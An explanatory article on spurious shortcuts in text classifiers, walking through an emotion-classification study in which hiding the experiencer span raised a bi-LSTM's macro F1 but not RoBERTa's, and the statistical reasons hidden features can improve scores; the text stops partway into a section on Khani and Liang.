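# Spurious shortcuts in text classifiers: what it means when hiding part of the input improves accuracy

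## Text classifiers, labelled spans and spurious shortcuts

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam, or the emotion that a news headline expresses. It normally does best with the whole text, but sometimes its score rises when researchers hide a few words. *Experiencers, Stimuli, or Targets* (Oberländer, Reich and Klinger, 2020) reports an example. The researchers trained a small neural network to name the emotion in a news headline, once on the full text and once with a placeholder replacing the mention of the person who feels the emotion. On a scale from 0 to 100, the network scored 12 with the full headlines and 15 with the person hidden.

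Hiding the people may have helped because the network had associated particular people with particular emotions and now had to rely on the rest of the headline. But the gain disappeared when the same researchers repeated the comparison with a larger model, RoBERTa, whose score went from 31 to 30.

### How a text classifier learns

Most text classifiers learn from examples. People attach the correct label to each of a few thousand texts (the training set), and a learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its answers fit those labels as well as possible. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, explain the process with logistic regression, one of the simplest methods. The classifier turns a text into features, for instance how often a certain word occurs, and multiplies each feature by a weight. It adds up the results together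 with a constant *b*:

$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

The function 1/(1 + e^−z) then converts *z* into a probability between 0 and 1. In the textbook's film-review example, each positive word has a weight of 2.5 and each negative word a weight of −5.0. One review has three positive words and two negative ones. With four other features included, its *z* is 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70 that the review is favourable. Neural networks chain many such steps and learn their own features, but they also learn by reducing their error on the labelled examples.

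This procedure does not distinguish words that are legitimate evidence from words that are off limits. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) stresses that standard training pools all the examples and exploits whatever correlations the pool contains. "Furious" gets a high weight for anger because it helps to predict anger, and a surname can get one for the same reason.

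Researchers measure how well a classifier handles new texts by scoring it on a test set kept out of training. Oberländer and colleagues divided each of their datasets at random, with 80% for training, 10% for choices made during development and 10% for the test. A random split helps to reveal whether a classifier has merely memorised its examples. It is much less useful for revealing whether the classifier relies on oddities of the collection, because the training and test texts come from the same place and period. Such reliance tends to show only under distribution shift, when later data differs from the data the model was trained on. The audit *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) summarises an influential account of shortcut learning as describing decision rules that work on the benchmark and fail once the distribution changes.

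Developers pretrain a model such as RoBERTa by training it on large amounts of general text. Other people then fine-tune it for a task by continuing the training on that task's labelled examples. The small network in the opening case started with only ready-made numerical representations of single words, and had to learn from the headlines how words combine. A third option is to prompt a large language model, which means asking it for the label in plain words.

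### Accuracy and macro F1

Accuracy is the share of texts that a classifier labels correctly. A poor classifier can have high accuracy when one class is much more common than the others. For example, if 70 of 100 test headlines express anger, 20 joy and 10 fear, a program that labels every headline "anger" has an accuracy of 70%.

Macro F1 corrects for this by scoring each class separately. Precision is the share of the classifier's "fear" answers that are right, and recall is the share of the real fear headlines that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), which stays low if either is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all classes, so that the 10 fear headlines count for as much as the 70 angry ones. A classifier that makes some effort on every class might produce this:

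| Class | Headlines in class | Times predicted | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 70 | 74 | 60 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Joy | 20 | 18 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Fear | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Its accuracy is 74%, only four percentage points above that of the program that always predicts "anger". Its macro F1 is 0.60, compared with 0.27 for that program, which scores zero on joy and fear.

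The same property makes macro F1 jumpy. Suppose the classifier gets one more fear headline right, which it had previously called anger. Accuracy rises by one point, but macro F1 goes from 0.60 to 0.63. That is a gain of three points, as large as the one in the opening case, and it comes from a single headline. (The real test set held about 500 headlines and the researchers averaged ten training runs, so one headline mattered less there. Rare classes still have an outsized pull.)

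*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that random guessing among *n* classes can reach a macro F1 of at most about 1/*n*. Oberländer and colleagues used a scheme of eight basic emotions for the headlines, so the maximum for guessing is about 12.5 on the 100-point scale. A score of 12 with the full text is therefore roughly what random guessing could achieve, and 15 is not much higher.

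Two different formulas are called macro F1. Here it always means the average of the class F1 scores. The other formula averages precision and recall over the classes first, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) proves that the two results can differ by as much as 0.5. Applied to the average precision and recall in the original paper, the other formula gives roughly 20 with the full text and 27 with the person hidden, which makes the effect look much bigger than it does with the average of the class scores.

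### Labelled spans and the gain from hiding

A span is a continuous stretch of words that someone has labelled with a role or a type. The headlines in the opening case come from the corpus described in *GoodNewsEveryone* (Bostan, Kim and Klinger, 2020), which paid online annotators helped build. One headline, about a helicopter that landed in a nature reserve, begins "A couple infuriated officials by landing their helicopter". The emotion is anger. "Officials" is the experiencer, the person or group who feels the emotion, and "infuriated" is the cue, the wording that signals it. "A couple" is the target, the people the anger is directed at. The landing is the cause, which some papers call the stimulus.

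Hiding a span, which many papers call masking, means deleting its words or replacing them with a placeholder. With the experiencer hidden, the example begins "A couple infuriated X by landing their helicopter". Some annotators marked "infuriated officials" as the experiencer, and Bostan and colleagues used a rule about overlapping answers to shorten this to "officials". If they had kept the longer span, hiding the experiencer would also have removed the clearest sign of anger.

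The gain from hiding is the score with the span hidden minus the score with the full text. In the opening case it is +3 for the small network and −1 for RoBERTa.

### One name in angry headlines

An invented example helps to distinguish several terms that are easily confused. Suppose a team collects 1,000 headlines over eight weeks, and 250 of them express anger. A politician called Marlow appears in 50 headlines, and 40 of those are angry because the papers widely covered her decision to close a hospital during those weeks. Headlines that name her are therefore angry 80% of the time, compared with 25% for all headlines.

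This regularity is a dataset artefact because it results from how the team collected the data. Over five years of headlines, Marlow's name might have appeared with the usual mix of emotions. The artefact exists before anyone trains a model, and anyone can find it by counting, but counting can't determine whether it is misleading. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) defines an artefact as any attribute whose presence changes the probability of a label. Taken literally, that definition covers "furious" as much as "Marlow". The two words differ in their relevance to the task, since someone who wants to know which emotion a headline expresses has good reason to look at "furious" but no reason to look at who is in the news.

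The artefact becomes a spurious shortcut only if a trained model uses it. For example, a simple classifier might label the headline "Marlow opens new library" as angry or not angry. Suppose the other words and the constant add up to *z* = −0.85, which gives a 30% probability of anger. If training has given "Marlow" a weight of 1.7, *z* becomes +0.85, the probability rises to 70%, and the classifier labels a cheerful headline as angry. If the name's weight has stayed at zero, the model has no shortcut, even though the data contain the same artefact.

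Reliance is how much a trained model's prediction changes when only the feature in question changes. Researchers usually measure it with a counterfactual edit, a minimal rewrite that alters one feature and leaves the correct label the same. Here one would swap "Marlow" for a surname with no particular link to anger. If the probability falls from 70% to 30%, the model's reliance on the name for this headline is 40 percentage points. Reliance is measured on one trained model's answers to nearly identical texts, whereas the gain from hiding is the difference between two overall scores, often from separately trained models. A model can rely heavily on a name without any gain from hiding it. In a test set from the same eight weeks, for example, the link between Marlow and anger would mostly produce correct answers.

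Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, created a real counterpart to Marlow by planting actors' names in film reviews, so that one name went with praise and another with criticism. Experimenters who plant such a link know where to look for the shortcut, which researchers using naturally collected headlines don't know in advance.

In causal analysis, a confounder is a common cause of two variables. In the example, the confounder is the hospital closure, not Marlow's name, because the closure both put her name into headlines and made headlines angry. Machine learning researchers use the word more loosely, and Oberländer and colleagues call a role a confounder when hiding it raises the score. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends keeping the word for its causal meaning and using "shortcut" otherwise. That is sensible,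 because a rise in the score does not establish a common cause, and some misleading associations have none. Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish two other origins. The label may produce the feature, as it would if headline writers dropped Marlow's title whenever a story was angry. Or the association may arise from selection, for example if the team kept mainly headlines that combined a famous name with an angry tone.

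The survey also separates associations that sampling creates from those that exist in the world at large. If Marlow really did make people angry year after year, a longer collection period would not remove the pattern. It would still be spurious for this task, since "Marlow opens new library" does not express anger, however unpopular she is. As Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, whether it comes from chance or from a third variable. Bell and Wang reviewed the machine-learning literature and found that researchers there rarely apply that test. Instead, these researchers ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, holds on new data, is one a person would use, or does harm. These standards can conflict. For example, a lasting link between Marlow and anger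 would hold on new data but still be irrelevant to the task. The standard here is relevance to the task, so a spurious shortcut is an association between a feature and the label that the model uses and that holds in the training data but is not relevant to the task.

### Two questions about a gain

When hiding a span improves accuracy, two questions therefore remain. The first is whether the gain is real or would vanish with another training run, another split of the data or another placeholder. If it is real, the second is what the model had learned from the full text that made it do worse. One possible answer is that it had learned that certain people are always angry, but this needs separate evidence because several other explanations are also compatible with a higher score.

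The investigator first repeats the hiding test enough times to rule out chance, then looks for the cue. One aid is a partial-input baseline, a classifier trained on only one part of the text, such as the names, to see how much that part predicts by itself. Counterfactual edits then show whether the full-text model relies on the cue, and repeating the tests with stronger pretrained models shows whether the problem persists beyond the original classifier. The investigator needs these results to decide soundly whether to hide the span, keep it or replace it with something more neutral.

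## The emotion experiments in which hiding a span raised the score

The headline result came from a larger experiment. Oberländer and colleagues wanted to know which words in a text let a classifier infer the emotion, so they hid several kinds of span in turn and compared the scores. They suspected the experiencer might mislead a classifier, and they expected the cue to help most.

### Roles, corpora and settings

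In their example sentence, "John hates cars because they pollute the environment", John is the experiencer, "hates" is the cue, "cars" is the target and "pollute the environment" is the stimulus. They took their texts from five existing corpora in which annotators had labelled at least one of these roles.

| Corpus | Kind of text | Texts | Average length in words | Labelled roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
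| Emotion Cause Analysis (ECA) | English literature | 2,558 | 62 | stimulus 2,485 |
| Emotion-Stimulus | Single sentences | 2,414 | 21 | stimulus 820 |
| REMAN | Three-sentence passages from literature | 1,720 | 72 | cue 1,720, stimulus 609, experiencer 1,050, target 706 |
| ElectoralTweets | Tweets about the 2012 US election | 4,056 | 19 | cue 2,930, stimulus 2,427, experiencer 29, target 2,824 |
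| GoodNewsEveryone | News headlines | 5,000 | 13 | cue 4,736, stimulus 4,798, experiencer 3,458, target 4,474 |

This gives 14 role-corpus pairs. The experiencer pair for ElectoralTweets provides little evidence, because the corpus has only 29 labelled experiencers. The person who feels the emotion in a tweet is usually its author, whom the text does not mention.

For each pair the researchers compared four settings. With the stimulus as the role in question, the classifier received these inputs:

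| Setting | Input |
|---|---|
| As is | John hates cars because they pollute the environment |
| Without the role | John hates cars because they X X X |
| Only the role | X X X X X pollute the environment |
| Position marked | John hates cars because they [pollute the environment] |

One X replaced each hidden word, so the classifier could still see where the span had been and how long it was.

The small network in the opening case was a bi-LSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network), which reads a text word by word in both directions. It used ready-made GloVe vectors, which represent each word by the same 300 numbers wherever it appears, whereas RoBERTa's representation of a word depends on the words around it. Oberländer and colleagues thought the bi-LSTM might suit the experiment better because they were replacing words in the input, while RoBERTa's pretraining might make up for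 the small corpora. They averaged results over ten training runs for the bi-LSTM and five for RoBERTa. They tuned the training settings on ECA, which may be one reason the bi-LSTM did so badly on some of the other corpora.

They also set out in advance how they would interpret the scores. If a role carried useful information, hiding it should lower the score, and marking its position might raise the score. If the role was a confounder, a term they use loosely, hiding it should raise the score.

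### Three gains in 14 comparisons

These are the bi-LSTM's macro F1 scores, on the 100-point scale:

| Corpus | Role | As is | Without | Gain from hiding | Only | Position marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECA | Stimulus | 39 | 48 | **+9** | 23 | 51 |
| Emotion-Stimulus | Stimulus | 90 | 90 | 0 | 18 | 92 |
| REMAN | Cue | 25 | 8 | −17 | 8 | 19 |
| REMAN | Stimulus | 25 | 19 | −6 | 4 | 12 |
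| REMAN | Experiencer | 25 | 19 | −6 | 6 | 21 |
| REMAN | Target | 25 | 9 | −16 | 3 | 21 |
| ElectoralTweets | Cue | 25 | 22 | −3 | 15 | 23 |
| ElectoralTweets | Stimulus | 25 | 21 | −4 | 11 | 27 |
| ElectoralTweets | Experiencer | 25 | 24 | −1 | 7 | 20 |
| ElectoralTweets | Target | 25 | 26 | **+1** | 14 | 21 |
| GoodNewsEveryone | Cue | 12 | 10 | −2 | 5 | 10 |
| GoodNewsEveryone | Stimulus | 12 | 5 | −7 | 7 | 9 |
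| GoodNewsEveryone | Experiencer | 12 | 15 | **+3** | 5 | 13 |
| GoodNewsEveryone | Target | 12 | 8 | −4 | 5 | 11 |

The score rose in three comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell in ten. The largest fall, from 25 to 8, came from hiding the cue in REMAN. This is unsurprising because every REMAN passage has a labelled cue, and the most common cues include "love" and "afraid", which nearly name the emotion.

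The one-point gain from hiding the target in ElectoralTweets is too small to mean much, because hiding the experiencers in the same corpus also changed the score by a point, even though it altered at most 29 of the 4,056 tweets.

The gain for the stimulus in ECA is much larger, and the paper's appendix offers a plausible reason. In "his angry outbreak saddened me", the stimulus is "his angry outbreak" and the correct label is sadness. Hiding the stimulus removes "angry", which names a different emotion, and leaves "saddened". But the network scored even higher, at 51, when the input included the stimulus and marked where it began and ended. Anger improved most in that setting, with its F1 rising from 13 to 40. So the problem was probably that the network had trouble separating the emotion in the described event from the emotion the event caused, rather than that the stimulus words were harmful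 in themselves. This is a different fault from associating a name with a feeling.

Of the three gains, only the three-point gain from hiding the experiencer in GoodNewsEveryone points to a shortcut based on who feels the emotion. The appendix gives little evidence for this shortcut. It lists two headlines from this corpus that the classifier got wrong with the full text. The classifier labelled "Djokovic happy to carry on cruising" as surprise instead of joy. Hiding the stimulus ("to carry on cruising") corrected the answer, but hiding Djokovic did not. The same happened with a headline about Donald Trump being upbeat on a trade deal.

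### Headlines from eight months of 2019

There are still good reasons to suspect that mentions of people in these headlines act as shortcuts. Bostan and colleagues collected the headlines every day from March to October 2019 from 82 news sources, nearly all of them listed on a chart that rates US news outlets for political bias and reliability. They selected some headlines at random and others by the number of emotion words, by the presence of named people, organisations or places, or by popularity on Twitter and Reddit. Three annotators judged the emotion in each of 9,932 headlines. The 5,000 with the best agreement then went to five annotators, who labelled the emotion again along with the roles.

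A few months of news can tie a public figure to one emotion, as with Marlow. Choosing headlines by named entities and popularity probably strengthens the effect. "Trump" appears 401 times in the experiencer spans, about once for every nine spans. Other frequent words include "Biden", "Sanders" and "Mueller", the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election.

Oberländer and colleagues also plotted the emotions of headlines containing the corpus's most frequent words. Except for "Biden", these words were more common in angry headlines than expected from the corpus as a whole, and less common in headlines expressing pleasant surprise. This pattern is a dataset artefact, but the plot combines all the roles, and "Trump" also appears 345 times as part of a target. A link between Trump and anger could therefore come largely from headlines in which other people are angry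 at him, and hiding the experiencer would not remove his name from those headlines.

The labels also make it hard for any classifier to score well. When Bostan and colleagues asked for the dominant emotion, two annotators gave the same answer only 17% of the time. Their kappa was 0.09, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The vote was tied for 1,688 headlines, and the researchers settled those labels themselves.

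### RoBERTa's results

The same comparisons with RoBERTa gave these macro F1 scores:

| Corpus | Role | As is | Without | Gain from hiding | Only | Position marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECA | Stimulus | 68 | 7 | −61 | 7 | 73 |
| Emotion-Stimulus | Stimulus | 98 | 99 | +1 | 5 | 98 |
| REMAN | Cue | 66 | 5 | −61 | 5 | 78 |
| REMAN | Stimulus | 66 | 47 | −19 | 4 | 43 |
| REMAN | Experiencer | 66 | 56 | −10 | 4 | 56 |
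| REMAN | Target | 66 | 42 | −24 | 3 | 42 |
| ElectoralTweets | Cue | 34 | 30 | −4 | 7 | 30 |
| ElectoralTweets | Stimulus | 34 | 34 | 0 | 11 | 32 |
| ElectoralTweets | Experiencer | 34 | 34 | 0 | 7 | 34 |
| ElectoralTweets | Target | 34 | 34 | 0 | 7 | 33 |
| GoodNewsEveryone | Cue | 31 | 27 | −4 | 5 | 28 |
| GoodNewsEveryone | Stimulus | 31 | 7 | −24 | 23 | 34 |
| GoodNewsEveryone | Experiencer | 31 | 30 | −1 | 5 | 33 |
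| GoodNewsEveryone | Target | 31 | 5 | −26 | 5 | 32 |

(The 66 for REMAN must contain a slip. The average precision and recall listed beside it are 67 and 60, and an average of class F1 scores cannot be higher than the midpoint of the two, which is about 64.)

None of the bi-LSTM's three gains recurs. The only rise is a single point on Emotion-Stimulus, where RoBERTa was already almost perfect.

Oberländer and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that a score that is already high leaves less room for improvement. This doesn't fit the headlines or the tweets very well, since RoBERTa scored only 31 and 34 on them. Even on ECA there was some room above 68, because marking the stimulus raised the score to 73. The other explanation, which they find more interesting, is that RoBERTa's context-dependent representations make up for the missing words. That would explain why hiding a span causes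 only a small loss, but it doesn't by itself explain why the gain disappeared. If the full text had misled RoBERTa as it supposedly misled the bi-LSTM, hiding the misleading words should still have helped. One would have to add that RoBERTa was not misled in the first place, or that the bi-LSTM's gain was a fluke.

The researchers say in their conclusion that the confounder results "should be taken with a grain of salt", because the switch to RoBERTa did not confirm them.

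### Why a score of 7 is not evidence against a shortcut

The model with the stimulus hidden had probably learned nothing on ECA, so the drop from 68 to 7 is weak evidence against the bi-LSTM's largest gain.

A model that gives every text the same label finds all the texts in one class and none in the others. Its recall is 100 for that class and 0 for the rest. The paper's detailed results list six emotions for ECA, so the average recall of such a model would be 100/6, or about 17. RoBERTa's recall with the stimulus hidden was 17. The other two figures fit as well. Suppose the label it always gave was correct for 26% of the test texts:

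$$\text{precision} = \frac{26}{6} \approx 4 \qquad\qquad \text{macro F1} = \frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{2 \cdot 26 \cdot 100}{26 + 100} \approx 7$$

The table lists a precision of 4 and an F1 of 7. Oberländer and colleagues do not report which labels the model gave, so this is an inference from the table. If it is right, all five training runs must have failed, or very nearly, because a single successful run with a recall of 70 would have raised the average recall to 27.

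A comparison with a failed model can't show whether RoBERTa had a shortcut. The test requires two working models, one that reads the full text and one that reads the text without the span. Without the stimulus, a working RoBERTa might have scored 60, which would mean the gain had disappeared, or 75, which would mean it had persisted. A lack of clues in the remaining text probably didn't cause RoBERTa's failure, since the much weaker bi-LSTM scored 48 on it. Something about the training in this setting is a more likely cause. The researchers have published their code, so others could rerun it.

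RoBERTa shows the same pattern in two other experiments, one hiding the cue in REMAN and the other hiding the target in GoodNewsEveryone. Neither large drop in score is therefore a good measure of how much the hidden words matter.

The bi-LSTM had a similar result with the stimulus hidden in GoodNewsEveryone, where its average recall was 10 and its F1 was 5. A model that always gives the same answer has an average recall of 10 only if there are ten classes, but the paper describes merging the labels into eight basic emotions. With ten classes, random guessing can reach a macro F1 of about 10 instead of 12.5, so the bi-LSTM's 12 on the full headlines would be slightly above guessing.

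The average precision in that case was 93, which makes sense only if a class that the network never predicted counted as 100. Under such a rule, a network can raise its average precision by never predicting some of the emotions. In the experiencer experiment, average precision on the headlines rose from 34 to 55 when the people were hidden, but because of this rule, the rise is not independent support for the gain in F1.

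For the experiencers, RoBERTa trained normally in both settings, so comparing the scores of 31 and 30 is fair, and they show no sign of a gain. They also don't prove that RoBERTa ignored the names, because the test headlines came from the same eight months as the training headlines.

### How the finding has travelled

According to the paper's abstract, stimuli and targets carry information about the emotion "across multiple corpora", while the experiencer "might be considered a confounder". Only three of the five corpora have labelled experiencers. Hiding them raised the score in GoodNewsEveryone, but with only one of the two models; it lowered the score in REMAN and barely changed it in ElectoralTweets. The paper's conclusion limits the confounder claim to the bi-LSTM on the GoodNewsEveryone headlines, whereas the abstract could easily be read as extending it to several corpora.

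Klinger, one of the three original researchers, is less cautious in his 2023 survey, *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* He writes that knowledge of the roles does affect emotion classification, in the experiencer's case "because of biases", and doesn't mention that the effect disappeared with RoBERTa.

No later study appears to have repeated the hiding test on these corpora. The closest, *Language Models (Mostly) Do Not Consider Emotion Triggers When Predicting Emotion* (Singh, Caragea and Li, 2023), examined a related question without hiding any text. Three linguistics students highlighted the words that triggered the emotion in 900 social media posts, which is roughly what the stimulus labels record. The study then applied SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction, to a fine-tuned model called EmoBERTa. The words that mattered most to the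 model overlapped little with the highlighted triggers, with an F1 of about 0.2. Word importance correlated much more closely with phrases typical of a post's topic, at 0.82 to 0.96 depending on the source of the posts.

Singh and colleagues conclude that models are better at picking up the topics of a corpus than at understanding what causes an emotion. That would make it more plausible that a classifier could rely on the names of people in the news. But EmoBERTa classified these posts poorly, with a macro F1 between 0.34 and 0.48, and a word can contribute heavily to a prediction without making it worse. The study also has no experiencer labels, so it can't show whether the names in the headlines misled the bi-LSTM.

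## Why a classifier can do better with less text

Improving accuracy by hiding part of a text is surprising because a predictor based on the true relationship between texts and labels would never be less accurate with more text, since it could ignore any useless words. Real classifiers learn only from a limited set of examples, so a gain must come from how they learn, from the data, or from how the test scores their answers.

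### More information cannot hurt an ideal predictor

Let *n* be the name in a headline, *x* the rest of the headline and *y* its emotion. Suppose a predictor knows the true probability *P*(*x*, *n*, *y*) of every combination and always picks the most probable emotion given what it can see. Its accuracy with the name visible is on the left, and its accuracy with the name hidden is on the right:

$$\sum_x \sum_n \max_y P(x,n,y) \;\ge\; \sum_x \max_y \sum_n P(x,n,y)$$

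A predictor that can't see the name must give the same answer to all headlines that differ only in the name. If it can see the name, it can either use it or ignore it, so its best possible accuracy is at least as high. The best accuracies are equal if, for each set of remaining words *x*, the same emotion is most probable whatever the name.

Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues (2012), in *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features*, remark that pattern recognition researchers treat this result as a postulate and seldom write out the proof. In decision theory, I. J. Good proved a more general version in 1967, showing that a rational agent never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it acts. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank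 Ramsey. According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), the theorem can fail when the agent's choice changes the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, as happens in games against other players. Headline classification doesn't have this problem because labelling a headline "angry" has no effect on its emotion.

Real classifiers don't know the true probabilities. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, add that most learning algorithms only approximate the best rule for the data they have, because searching for it would take too long. They ran C4.5, which builds a tree of questions about the features, on an artificial problem with three relevant features and three irrelevant ones. Five of the tree's 15 questions concerned irrelevant features, and its error rate was 24.3%. When the same algorithm received only the relevant features, it could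 no longer build questions from irrelevant ones, and the error rate fell to 11.1%.

The guarantee also covers only the score that the predictor is designed to maximise. Most classifiers pick the most probable label, which is the right strategy for accuracy but not for macro F1. Suppose 110 of 1,000 headlines express fear, and the word "warning" appears in all 110 and in 90 others. Without names, an ideal predictor labels all 200 as fear and gets 910 of the 1,000 right. Now suppose the names are visible, and 45 of the 200 headlines name a government minister. Of those 45, 35 express fear. Only 75 of the other 155 do, so "not fear" becomes the better answer for them. The predictor now gets 915 right, but it finds only 35 of the 110 fearful headlines, and its macro F1 falls from 0.83 to 0.70. Hiding the ministers' names would raise macro F1 by 13 points, even though the predictor had used them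 correctly. The emotion experiments reported macro F1, so this could have contributed to their gains.

The remaining explanations concern what a classifier learns. They assume that the gain isn't due to chance or to a placeholder that leaks information about the label.

### When names change their associations

Suppose angry and non-angry headlines are equally common, and every headline contains a context cue and a name. The cue points to the correct label 80% of the time. In the training data the name agrees with the label 90% of the time, because some people appear mostly in angry headlines and others mostly in calm ones. For a given label, whether the name agrees is independent of whether the cue does. Logistic regression then gives each of them a weight equal to its log-odds:

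$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.39 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 2.20$$

When the cue and the name suggest the same label, the classifier is 97% confident. When they conflict, the name outweighs the cue, 2.20 to 1.39 in log-odds, and the classifier is 69% confident in the name's label. It therefore always chooses the label the name suggests, and its test accuracy equals the share of test examples in which that label is correct. A classifier that isn't given the name has to use the cue and scores 80%.

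| Name agrees with label in test data | Accuracy with full text | Accuracy with name hidden | Gain from hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80% | −10 |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 70% | 70% | 80% | +10 |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | +30 |
| 30% | 30% | 80% | +50 |

Hiding the name improves accuracy whenever the agreement rate in the test data is below 80%. At 70%, the name is still informative because it predicts better than chance. An ideal predictor adjusted to the new rate would give the name a weight of 0.85, follow the cue whenever the two conflict, and score 80% with the name visible. The ten-point gain therefore means that the weight of 2.20 is now too high, not that the name has become useless.

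The threshold depends on how much other evidence the text contains. If each headline has two independent cues that are each right 80% of the time, their combined weight when they agree is 2.77, which is enough to outweigh the name. The name determines the prediction only in the 32% of headlines where the cues conflict. A classifier without the name would guess on these, so hiding the name helps only if the name's agreement rate with the label falls below 50%.

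Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, found large shifts of this kind in posts from the Chinese social network Weibo that fact-checkers or others had labelled as real or fake news. From 2010 to 2017, 97% of the 29 items that mentioned Donald Trump were real, compared with only 33% of the 144 items in 2018. All eight earlier items about the footballer Lionel Messi were real, but 89% of the 95 items from 2018 were fake. The change was smaller for some names, such as Apple, where the share of fake items rose from 62% to 74%.

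To make detectors less dependent on names, Zhu and colleagues trained a second model on the names alone, added its output to the detector's during training, and removed it for the test. On the 2018 Weibo items, this raised the macro F1 of a detector based on the pretrained model BERT from 0.760 to 0.771, and of a smaller recurrent network from 0.717 to 0.732. The method also dropped or masked random words during training, so reducing the dependence on names may not account for the whole improvement. The improvements were mostly smaller on an English dataset. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its items being about five times as long. The example with two cues supports this explanation, because a longer text usually contains more evidence that can outweigh a name.

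A prompted language model can have similar outdated associations from pretraining, for example about a named company. But a shift between training and test data probably doesn't explain the three-point gain on the emotion headlines, because Oberländer and colleagues split the headlines at random. In the worked example, a random split would keep the name's agreement rate near 90%, and hiding the name would lower accuracy by ten points.

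### Rare names and small samples

Names can also reduce accuracy without any shift if they appear too rarely in the training data. Suppose a name has no real link to anger and appears in three training headlines. If the two labels are equally common, there is a 25% chance that all three headlines have the same label. Among 400 such names, about 100 would seem to predict the label perfectly.

Logistic regression with no penalty on large weights keeps increasing the weight of such a name, because each increase fits the three headlines slightly better. Once that weight exceeds the cue's weight of 1.39, the classifier's accuracy on new headlines with that name falls from 80% to 50%. If the cue still outweighs each of the other 300 names, accuracy across headlines with these 400 names is about 72.5%. Hiding the names would bring it back to 80%.

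Even a name with a real link to the label can be worth hiding. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) shows the same effect in linear regression, where a model that leaves out a genuine predictor sometimes predicts better than the true model. Suppose the true relationship is *y* = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + noise, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are uncorrelated. Keeping *x*₂ adds an expected squared error of *x*₂² times the variance of the estimate of β₂, since the estimate will be somewhat off. Dropping *x*₂ instead adds *x*₂²β₂², because the model misses its effect. Dropping it is therefore better when

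$$\beta_2^2 < \mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_2)$$

This rule applies only roughly to logistic regression, but it suggests how many appearances a name needs to be useful. A name that truly agrees with the label 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, or 0.16 when squared. With *m* appearances, the variance of the estimated weight is about 4.2/*m*, so the name is worth keeping only after about 25 appearances. A name that agrees 90% of the time is worth keeping after about three. The most harmful names are therefore likely to be those that appear rarely and have little or no real link to the label.

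Kuncheva and colleagues describe a general pattern called the peaking phenomenon. Once a classifier has a certain number of features, each additional one raises the error, because a finite dataset gives only imperfect estimates of the probabilities.

Neural networks can learn a spurious pattern from very few examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed visual pattern to a few training images of one class, out of at least 50,000 images. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often the network's probability for that class rose noticeably. When the pattern was strong random noise, one to three altered training images were enough to produce a clear effect. Accuracy on unaltered test images hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. These experiments used images, and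 a spurious cue in text, such as a name in a sentence, may behave differently.

Rare names are still a plausible source of the gain on the emotion headlines, since many of the people in them probably appear only a few times. Oberländer and colleagues also let training adjust the numerical representation of each word, which makes it easier for a network to associate a single name with an emotion. Their plot of the most frequent words wouldn't show associations with rare names.

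### When training favours the easier feature

More data doesn't always solve the problem, because the training method can favour a misleading feature over a reliable one. Puli, Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023). Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and 300 numerical features. One feature always equals the label. Another, the shortcut, has the same sign as the label in 90% of training examples but is ten times as large. The other 298 are random noise.

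A logistic regression trained on 1,000 examples got all of them right. It got fewer than 40% right on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, even though another feature always gave the correct answer.

After the model has classified every training example correctly, it can still reduce the error that training minimises by raising its confidence. Gradient descent, the usual training method, then tends towards the smallest weights that put every example at least a fixed distance on the correct side of the boundary. Moving an example one unit takes a weight of 1 on the perfect feature but only 0.1 on the shortcut, which is ten times as large. Relying on the shortcut misclassifies about 100 of the training examples, but the model can fit these by using the noise. Puli and colleagues prove that this combination has smaller weights than any solution that relies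 mainly on the perfect feature, provided the shortcut is large enough and wrong rarely enough, and there are enough noise features.

Despite the paper's title, its test data differed greatly from the training data, but the model would have made mistakes even without that shift. It got about 90% of test examples right when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% when it didn't. If the shortcut had agreed with the label 90% of the time in the test data, as it did in training, overall accuracy would have been about 84%. Using the reliable feature, the model could have reached 100%.

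Puli and colleagues also divided real comments from CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic language, into 16 groups by label and by the demographic identity mentioned. Standard training reached 60.1% accuracy on the worst group, while four training methods that discourage very large distances from the boundary reached between 67.8% and 69.9%. This suggests that the training method contributes to reliance on identity words. The theory assumes that some feature determines the label perfectly, so it applies less directly to the emotion headlines, where annotators disagreed so often that probably no feature does.

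### When removing a spurious feature raises the error

So far, hiding a misleading feature has mostly helped, but Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that it can also do harm, even if the feature contains no information that the other features lack.

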